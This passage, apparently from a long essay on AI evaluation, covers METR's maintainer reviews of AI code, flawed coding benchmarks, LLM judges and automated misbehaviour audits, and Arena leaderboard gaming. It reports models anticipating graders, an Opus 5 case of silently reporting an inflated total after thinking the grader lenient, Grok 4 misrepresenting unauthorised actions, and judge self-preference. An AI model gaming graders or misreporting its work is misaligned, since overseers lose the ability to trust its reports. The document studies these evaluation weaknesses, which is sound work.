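The value of s is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.81, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The table applies different error rates to METR's averages. The false-yes rate affects only the changes that passed the tests.

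| Maintainers' error rates | Share of AI changes worth merging | Gap below the test score |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 23% | 35 points |
| s = 0.68, f = 0 (METR's correction) | 33% | 24 points |
| s = 0.68, f = 0.10 | 29% | 28 points |
| s = 0.55, f = 0 | 41% | 16 points |
| s = 0.81, f = 0 | 28% | 30 points |

The gap is substantial in every row, so METR's main finding does not depend on the details of its correction. METR's assumption about false acceptances favours the models.

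The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, which gives a hint about f. They accepted a failing change for only one of the 27 tasks involved. METR attributes this to faulty tests, but it could equally be a maintainer's mistake, which would put f at around 4%. Maintainers probably miss more of the bad changes that pass the tests, because those have subtler faults.

A better estimate would need known-bad changes mixed in with the known-good ones. Changes that projects merged and later had to undo are a natural source. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then splitting the remaining checks between the two kinds to make the final estimate as precise as possible. Under its variance formula, with s = 0.68 and f = 0.10, about 18 of METR's 47 calibration reviews would have gone to known-bad changes.

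### Good solutions that fail the tests

METR assumed that a change which fails the tests would also fail review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often this assumption can be wrong on difficult tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

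In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, the human fix for one mathematical task dealt with three separate bugs, but the description given to the model covers only one.

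These flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and problems outside the audit may be flawed too. Brand and Denain had estimated 5–10% a year earlier. The result is hard to compare with METR's finding of one task in 27, because OpenAI deliberately examined the problems most likely to be faulty. METR's small sample came from a pilot and a later check, and one in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. If the tests do fail many good changes, METR's method understates what maintainers would accept, and the real gap is smaller.

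A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized details that the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. All the leading models OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Maintainer review does not solve this problem, because a memorized copy of the human fix is as good as the original.

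OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

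It took engineers' judgment to establish how far anyone could trust these test results. OpenAI had already relied on such judgment when it built SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, but many bad tests still got through. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

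### When reviewers' standards move

METR does not claim the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR also expects better instructions would remove many complaints about quality. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and developers have since released stronger models.

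Any forecast of what maintainers will accept is also limited by possible changes in their standards, which METR warns may shift substantially as AI writes and reviews more of the code. Within the study, METR found that maintainers were neither harsher nor more lenient when they reviewed another model's solution to a problem they had already seen. But the study paid maintainers for their reviews, with a bonus for those that peers rated highly, whereas ordinary reviewers have a queue to clear.

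*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their merged pull requests using AI. Within ten months they had nearly doubled them. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling twice as many. Automated reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did, and the human reviewers who remained increasingly approved changes without comment.

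The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. This is reassuring, although developers can only undo faults that somebody notices. The company had made its reviewers' approvals part of its measure of success while giving them less time for each one.

Suppose half of the proposed changes are good, and reviewers begin to hurry, so that s rises from 0.68 to 0.85 and f from 0.10 to 0.40. Acceptance then rises from 39% to about 63% without any improvement in the code. METR could check for such a shift by having maintainers review the same 47 human changes, and some of the old AI ones, again in a few years.

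### Research that ran correctly and failed

Tests can settle whether a bug is gone. Research has no equivalent test, yet forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend heavily on how well AI agents can do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

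One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by adjusting its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1, both clear rejections.

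The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script that reproduced every result. An automated check that reran the code and compared the numbers would have found little wrong, though it could have caught that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

The serious faults were in the reasoning. In the alarm project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen also recognised that the alarm the agent proposed instead was other researchers' work.

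In the personality project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. An accurate count of those words could still be a poor measure of personality. The other reviewer, David Africa, also objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand, and that the results did not extend to a set of ten. To see these problems, a reader has to know what would qualify as an answer to the research question.

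The reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Africa remarked in an aside to the review that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", a comparison no outside referee could have made. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others can check them. The scores were so low that bias probably did not change the verdicts, though two papers are a small sample. The team repeated the alarm project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, but it could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

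Blind conference review would have removed the conflict of interest, but it is inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice tested this by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.33. By comparison, METR's maintainers would have approved 68% of the human-written changes that had already been merged.

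Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators forecast the verdict. Their median probability that the original authors would give at least a weak acceptance was 30%. They correctly expected the agents to show poor judgment, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents could also consult AI reviewers. The one built into their own system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. An outside reviewing tool rated early drafts more favourably, and the agents gave its praise too much weight. The built-in reviewer saw only bad papers, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything. Giving it the two original papers to review as well would have begun to test this. METR had the reverse problem with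 the 47 good changes.

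## Language models as judges of work and of misbehaviour

The built-in reviewer that never accepted a paper in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was an LLM judge. Developers use such judges mainly because people are slow. An expert needs more than an hour to compare two pieces of professional work. Anthropic now puts each new Claude model through about 4,100 simulated investigations, far more than its staff could read closely. In both cases a model's verdict replaces a person's, so evaluators need to know how often the two would differ and whether that rate changes when they upgrade the judge.

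### How the judge produces a score

An evaluator gives the judge an item, such as a report, a piece of code or a conversation transcript, along with instructions and usually a rubric describing what deserves each score. The judge writes its reasons and a score, and an ordinary program extracts the score from the text. The evaluator then has people score some of the same items and compares their scores with the judge's.

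How the evaluator presents the items can change the result. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B grade eleven models' answers as "great", "ok" or "bad", and supplied the correct answer where the dataset had one. They showed it all eleven answers to a question at once. When they showed it each answer alone, its grades separated the models less clearly, so an answer's grade depended partly on the answers shown with it.

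A judge can pick the better of two items instead of scoring each on a scale. Nobody then has to define a 7 out of 10, but the judge may favour the first or second item because of its position. In *Measuring Eval Awareness*, Menon found this position bias in judges deciding which of two transcripts looked more like real use of an AI. An evaluator can run every pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

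Language models generate text partly at random, so a judge may give the same item a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that appears on every run, such as a bias towards long answers.

### Experts and an automated grader on GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, based on work they had done. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. For these, it showed experts in the relevant occupation the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional, and asked them to rank the pieces. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

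The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts' rankings combined several qualities into one preference. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and following instructions. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

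OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts. To measure how well it did, Patwardhan and colleagues counted a verdict as 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts, H₁ and H₂, is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two graders score 1 if they pick the same side, 0.5 if only one calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite sides. By this measure, two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time on average, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

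Like other raw agreement figures, these overstate how well the graders judge, because a grader that called every pair a tie without opening the files would score at least 50%. Agreement is even easier when the model is weak, which is why both agreement figures were highest for the least capable models. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would have agreed with the experts on roughly 87% of them, ignoring ties. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use Cohen's kappa, which they consider less suitable for scores with a middle value.

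The 65.7% figure also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python code, lacks some fonts and struggles with sounds other than speech.

### What the experts' disagreement implies

It is tempting to treat 71% as the best any grader could do. In fact, a grader that always gave the majority opinion could agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another. Ignore ties, and let v be the share of qualified experts who would prefer the model's work in a given comparison. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability

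v² + (1 − v)².

A grader that sides with the majority agrees with a random expert with probability v or 1 − v, whichever is larger.

If opinion divided in the same proportion on every comparison, 70.8% agreement would imply a split of about 82 to 18, and a grader that always sided with the majority would reach 82%. If the experts were instead unanimous on about 42% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, no grader could exceed 70.8%, because half the experts would disagree with any verdict on a divided comparison. The highest agreement a grader could reach is therefore between 71% and 82%, and the automated grader falls 5 to 17 percentage points short of it. If the split is always 82 to 18, a single expert disagrees with the majority 18% of the time and the automated grader does so about 26% of the time.

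Disagreement between experts also pulls win rates towards 50%. With the same 82-to-18 split, a model whose work most experts preferred on a third of tasks would win about 39% of individual comparisons, which is GPT-5's win rate. This disagreement can account for some of a model's apparent progress towards parity with professionals.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated GPT-5's work better than the human's 23% of the time, acceptable but not as good about half the time, and catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, only about 3% of the time. A lost comparison is therefore weak evidence that an employer couldn't use the work.

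### Marking its own maker's models

The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence of self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own responses. But a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also agree less with experts, so lower agreement alone doesn't establish favouritism. Testing for it would require comparing the grader's win rate for each model with the experts' win rate for the same work.

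A re-run of the benchmark comes close to that comparison. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of an open-source collection of AI tests, had GPT-5 do the tasks at a low reasoning setting and sent the work to OpenAI's grader, which gave it 47.3%, with a margin of 6.2 points. OpenAI's own leaderboard gives 34.6%, even with ties counted as wins. OpenAI's headline results come from expert verdicts, so a grader lenient towards models like itself could explain the gap. However, the re-run also gave GPT-5 different tools, so its work may have been better. Experts would have to grade the same files to tell these explanations apart.

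Inspect Evals also lets users replace OpenAI's grader with their own judge, so GDPval scores from two laboratories may not be comparable even if both used the same 220 tasks. A forecasting question about a GDPval score should therefore specify the grader as well as the benchmark.

Anthropic tests for self-preference more directly. For its September 2026 system card, the report published with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, it showed a model transcripts of bad behaviour, such as misleading answers or unauthorised actions. It told the model either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told the author was Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

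A bias of 0.1 matters only when comparing models with nearly equal scores. But the test measures only the effect of a label, and a judge might also recognise Claude's style without one. The OpenAI grader's trouble with OpenAI's models could have come from recognising their style.

In another Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned for longer, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. It did not choose other models more evenly.

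### Automated audits

Companies also use LLM judges to look for misconduct. To use Anthropic's *Petri*, a tool released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), cooperation with harmful requests and other conduct. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic reported, when it gave Petri away, that it had used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs now continues the tool as *Inspect Petri*, in collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

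Bloom, a companion tool, tests for one behaviour at a time. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model generates many scenarios meant to provoke it. A judge scores each resulting transcript from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

Whether a model has deceived someone is harder to establish than whether its code runs. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a story the user requested. The judge has to infer which from the transcript, and it can score only the behaviour that the auditor provoked. In the September card, Anthropic lists several areas to which its audit gives limited coverage, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and conversations in languages other than English.

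To check Bloom's judge, Anthropic staff labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate models. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Judge model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
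| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance, but 40 transcripts are too few to give precise figures. The true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with about three transcripts for each, so a judge could recognise flattery well and sabotage poorly, and the overall figure wouldn't show it.

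Anthropic staff labelled the transcripts, and the best-scoring judges were Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude on its own idea of good conduct, so Claude may match the labels partly because it learned the staff's standards. Labels from people outside the company would help show how much of the 0.86 reflects skill at reading transcripts.

Two judges can rank items identically and still disagree about how many are bad. Suppose one judge scores 18 of 100 transcripts above 7 and 12 at exactly 7. Bloom, which counts scores of 7 or more, would report a rate of 30%. A second judge that scored every transcript one point lower would correlate perfectly with the first, but Bloom would report 18%. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1's scores agreed especially well with people's at the extremes of the scale, which helps when the result depends on a threshold.

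Some models judge mistakes more severely than others. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had 16 models score coding agents' mistakes from 1 to 10. The 2,904 records contained failures that the researchers had inserted, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give higher severity scores than Claude's Sonnet and Opus models. If a company has people review every mistake scored 7 or higher, its choice of judge affects how many reviewers it needs.

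A model under test may also anticipate its judge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of the long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning, although the prompts did not. In exercises related to alignment, the rate was about 5% by the end. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes an expense audit in which the model noticed that it might be counting one receipt twice and planned, in its visible reasoning, to point this out. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", and the model then reported the inflated total without comment. A judge reading only the transcript could see the omission but not this possible reason for it.

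People who know that a language model will do the grading may also deliberately manipulate it through the work they submit.

### Drift in the published scores

Judge drift makes these scores hard to forecast, and so do changes to the test around the judge, which Anthropic's recent system cards show can happen quickly. The April figures below come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a reference page on the company's method, and the others come from the system cards.

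| Assessment in 2026 | Scenarios | Investigations per model | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Claude Mythos Preview | about 1,150 | 2,300 | about 30 kinds of behaviour |
| July, Claude Opus 5 | about 1,600 | 3,200 | condescension added |
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 2,100 | 4,100 | sandbox escape and motivated reasoning added |

In September the judge was Claude Mythos 5, one of the models being compared. It scored every transcript on nearly every kind of behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also received a score for harmful sexual content. Adding a thousand ordinary conversations would lower the average score for such content even if the model's behaviour had not changed. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

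Comparisons within one card are much safer. Mythos 5 judged both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, and found slightly more misaligned behaviour in the newer model. In July, it would have been reasonable to ask a forecaster whether Anthropic's next model would score better than Opus 5 in the same audit. But the answer to whether its score would fall below 2 out of 10 would have depended on scenarios and a judge that Anthropic had not yet chosen.

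Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and had it review a draft of the September assessment. The model called the draft accurate but usefully pointed out that the list of blind spots was incomplete. However, Mythos 5 had already judged the transcripts, so its review could also miss any kind of deception it had failed to recognise there.

Replacing the judge model is the most obvious source of drift. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. By April, newer versions had replaced all three, according to the companion page *Petri*. A lower deception score in April could have resulted from more honest models or more lenient judges.

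Changing the rubric has a similar effect even if the judge stays the same. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* criticises a change to one of Anthropic's thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. Under the old wording, a model reached the threshold if it could help people make and use such weapons. Under the new wording, it must be able to functionally replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that falls below the new threshold might still have reached the old one.

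The scenarios can change too. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to look less like tests, and several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that they had probably hidden the opportunities for such actions so well that some models missed them. The lower scores therefore did not show that the models had become more cautious.

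Human graders drift too, which is a problem because their labels are used to detect drift in the machine. Pandita and Homan (2026) point out that people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves over time. Reading the items can also change a grader's criteria. For example, someone labelling transcripts for flattery may start by marking any unearned compliment, then see a model praise a user's dangerous plan and decide that only harmful praise should count. The early labels then follow a different rule from the later ones, so an accurate judge that applied the final rule throughout would appear to make mistakes on the early transcripts.

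Bloom's normal procedure makes this kind of change likely, since researchers adjust the test on sample transcripts until it captures what they intend. This is a sensible way to work out what they mean by flattery, but graders should produce the labels used to check the judge after the definition has settled, or else label the early items again.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use the same version of the judge model, with the same prompt and settings, for every verdict. This is often impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* gives an example from research on how training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. Published work used a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge, and the paper's author can no longer reach that version through the same service. A score from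 a different judge can't show whether the original finding holds.

An evaluator can keep a permanent copy of a model whose weights are public, but that model may be a worse judge. GPT-OSS-120B was the only open-weight model among Bloom's 11 candidate judges, and it had the lowest correlation with human labels. A frozen judge also falls behind the models it assesses, and developers have years to learn what it rewards. For a question that resolves in 2030, an evaluator might still choose a mediocre judge that will be available then over a better one that may not be.

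Freezing the model does not fix a vague rubric. According to the same essay, the question "How aligned is this with human values?" mixes harmful advice with political opinions, odd remarks and answers from broken models. A frozen judge would consistently conflate them.

If the judge has to change, the evaluator can have the new one rescore old items. Suppose the old judge gave last year's model an average of 2.0 for deception, and the new judge gives the same transcripts 2.6. If the new judge gives this year's model 2.4, deception has fallen by 0.2 points on the new judge's standard. Comparing 2.4 with the old judge's 2.0 would have suggested that deception had risen.

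Re-scoring requires the evaluator to have kept the old transcripts, of which there are thousands for each model in Anthropic's audit. It also assumes that a shift measured on old behaviour applies to new behaviour, but a new judge may be harsher only on kinds of deception that older models never tried. Anthropic did something similar in its review of cheating and false reports during training, where it used one judge to grade episodes from every model since Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AISI went further when it tested Opus 5 and ran the older models through its evaluations again. That costs more, but it also removes differences caused by changes to the scenarios.

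A fixed reference set, a group of items with trusted human labels, shows whether a new judge is better or merely different. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) describes a small set of 72 summaries that experts had already rated. The author used 24 to find the judge's mistakes and revise the rubric, another 24 to choose between revisions, and kept the last 24 for the final check. One revision failed at the second stage because it worsened several measures of agreement with the experts, although it improved the scores' calibration.

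The separate groups matter because a rubric adjusted to fit particular items will seem more accurate on those items than it really is. But with only 24 items in the final group, a judge that agrees with the experts 75% of the time could easily score from 58% to 92%. Larger sets are expensive in fields that need experts. On GDPval, an expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, at an estimated cost of $86. At those rates, three verdicts on each of 100 items would take about 545 hours and cost nearly $26,000. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, studies how few human labels an evaluator can manage with.

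Using several judges protects against the quirks of any one of them. Petri 2.0 ran 181 scenarios with two auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. This triples the cost of judging, and the benefit is smaller than it appears if the judges make similar mistakes. Write σ² for the variance of one judge's error and ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the average error of k judges is

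σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With ρ = 0.5, three judges reduce the typical error by only 18%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%.

A panel also spreads self-preference without eliminating it. Suppose each of Petri's judges favours its own maker's models by 0.3 points. The average would then favour models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by 0.1 point each, but not models from xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Anthropic found better evidence than the average score when it examined the transcripts of xAI's Grok 4, which had stood out for deceiving users. The model repeatedly acted without instructions and then misrepresented what it had done.

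### Gooen's proposal to sample judgments

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, proposed a broader kind of panel in December 2025. His essay *Opinion Fuzzing* recommends putting the same question to several models in 4 to 20 wordings, and sometimes having the models answer as different people, such as a specialist or a sceptic. The evaluator then studies both the average answer and how the answers vary.

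In Gooen's invented example, one model puts the chance that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030 at about 65%. Repeating the question with other wordings and models produces answers spread over 50 percentage points. Asking whether the target is "achievable" raises the estimate by about 12 points, and one model consistently gives lower estimates when asked to answer as a policy analyst. After correcting for such effects, the evaluator arrives at 55–65%, which is close to the first answer, and now knows how much the estimate depended on the wording.

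Simpler versions are already common in forecasting. Gooen reports that 76% of prize winners in one of Metaculus's competitions for AI forecasters queried a model repeatedly and took the average or median. The top performer took eight answers from two models, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest.

Varying the prompt and the judge addresses an error that a larger test can't reduce. Suppose scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, between wordings with one of 5, and between judge models with one of 6. If these variations are independent, the variance of the average over N items, K wordings and M models is

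20²/N + 5²/K + 6²/M.

With 400 items, one wording and one judge, the standard error is about 7.9 points. Using 1,600 items reduces it only to 7.8. Keeping 400 items but using 20 wordings and five judges reduces it to about 3.1.

The cost depends on the length of the item. Gooen calculates that 400 short queries would cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model, at prices from late 2025. An audit transcript might be 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. At the highest of those prices, judging one transcript 400 times would cost about $100, and judging all 4,100 transcripts in an audit that many times would cost more than $400,000 per model. An evaluator could instead run the full set of variations on about 40 random transcripts, for roughly $4,000, and use the results to estimate how uncertain the other scores are.

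Gooen suggests having another model direct the sampling. Given 400 queries, it might use the first 50 for a broad survey and most of the rest to investigate whatever looked odd. This would find the causes of disagreement with fewer queries, but it adds another judge whose choices affect the answer. Gooen also thinks the simulated roles need testing before they become central to the method, because a model playing a sceptic may not disagree the way a real sceptic would. He had built an early tool for comparing models' opinions, but in June 2026 he announced that his research institute was going into maintenance mode.

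He acknowledges that models trained on similar data may share a blind spot, in which case hundreds of samples will produce a narrow range around the wrong score. To detect this, a person still has to establish what happened in some of the transcripts.

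## Public votes that decide which AI model is best

Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one or calls a tie, and the site then reveals which model wrote which answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count towards the ranking. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes and ranked 427 text models.

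People bet on the resulting table. From August 2025 to October 2026, trading on the prediction market Polymarket over which company would have the best AI model at the end of each month came to about $200 million, according to monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Anyone can check who is first in the table, so the bets are on a factual question. But the ranking depends on voters' opinions, and a developer who learns what voters like can change it.

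### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena therefore estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, give the formula. If models i and j have strengths πᵢ and πⱼ, the probability that i beats j is

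πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In terms of the ratings R, the probability that i wins is

1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 15th with 1,493. A 34-point lead means that voters comparing the two would prefer Gemini only 55% of the time.

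Arena first rated models with Elo, the chess system, which updates ratings after every game. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reports that switching to Bradley–Terry made the ratings much more stable.

The method can compare two models that were never paired, through the opponents they share, but only if the judging stays the same. On Arena, the judging changes. Singh and colleagues found that requests in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and that requests about mathematics and coding also became more common. This is judge drift in a crowd, and it happens even if no voter changes their mind. A model no longer on the site keeps a rating based on older requests. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one halfway through a shift in the tasks, and the ranking of the four changed.

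### Betting on a table

Traders on Polymarket use monthly contracts to bet on which company will have the top model. Traders on Kalshi, a rival exchange, bet on named models. Both exchanges settle their December 2026 contracts from the same table, but under different rules.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A named model | A company |
| Time of check on December 31 | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
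| Style control | Removed | Removed |
| Decided first by | Rank | Rank |
| If ranks tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher score, including hidden decimals, then alphabetical order |

Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The tie rules matter because Arena has often given models the same rank when it couldn't separate them statistically. In a table from April 2025 that Willison (2025) reproduced, four models shared second place with scores from 1,392 to 1,407. If models tie for first, the contract resolves in favor of the one with the higher score, although the gap may be due to chance.

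Settlement rules differ between contracts. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* lists a 2026 contract that ranked models by score alone and broke ties alphabetically, so "claude-opus-4-6" would have beaten "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" in a tie. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models Kalshi had listed came first, so all of Kalshi's contracts settled No. Someone who correctly predicted Google's rise could still have lost money by betting on the wrong Google model.

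Traders can therefore profit more from reading the rankings correctly than from knowing about AI. A newspaper story carried by Magzter describes how Foster McCoy, a day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025. He noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour OpenAI's new GPT-5, so he bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini and sold once others had followed him.

Traders can also vote. Near a 50% win rate, seven rating points correspond to about one percentage point of win rate, so a model with 5,000 votes would need roughly 100 extra wins to gain seven points. Since the site chooses the pairs, a trader trying to raise a model's rating would have to sit through many other battles to meet that model often enough. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it discards votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, as well as conversations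 in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. However, a voter who recognises a model by its style could avoid the second filter.

### The Llama 4 episode

The best-known case of tailoring a model to Arena's voters involved no false votes. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an "experimental chat version" that scored 1,417 on Arena. That score would have ranked second in the table from later that month, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,439.

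The version people could download was different from the experimental one, which Meta had tuned for "conversationality". Arena responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to Willison, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what Arena expected from developers. Arena promised to tighten its policies and added the released version to the leaderboard.

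That version ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews. By November 2026 it was 260th, still behind versions of all three. Meta said that it often experiments with variants. Willison quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying on a podcast a few weeks later that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that many such benchmarks are easy to game.

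Meta advertised the score of one model while releasing another. It also trained a model to give answers that voters like. A rule can forbid the first practice but hardly the second, because pleasing users is a large part of making a chatbot. Whether such training games the judge depends on what the vote is supposed to measure. If the question is which chatbot people enjoy talking to, a cheerful tone is a merit. But a contract on the "best AI model" suggests a broader standard, and voters who can't check an answer may reward a confident, well-formatted mistake.

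### Choosing the best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena in the weeks before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants active in the first three months of 2025. Developers saw the scores of all their variants, but Arena published scores only for the models they released.

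This inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests N of them, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of σ. The highest score will on average exceed the true rating by

c·σ,

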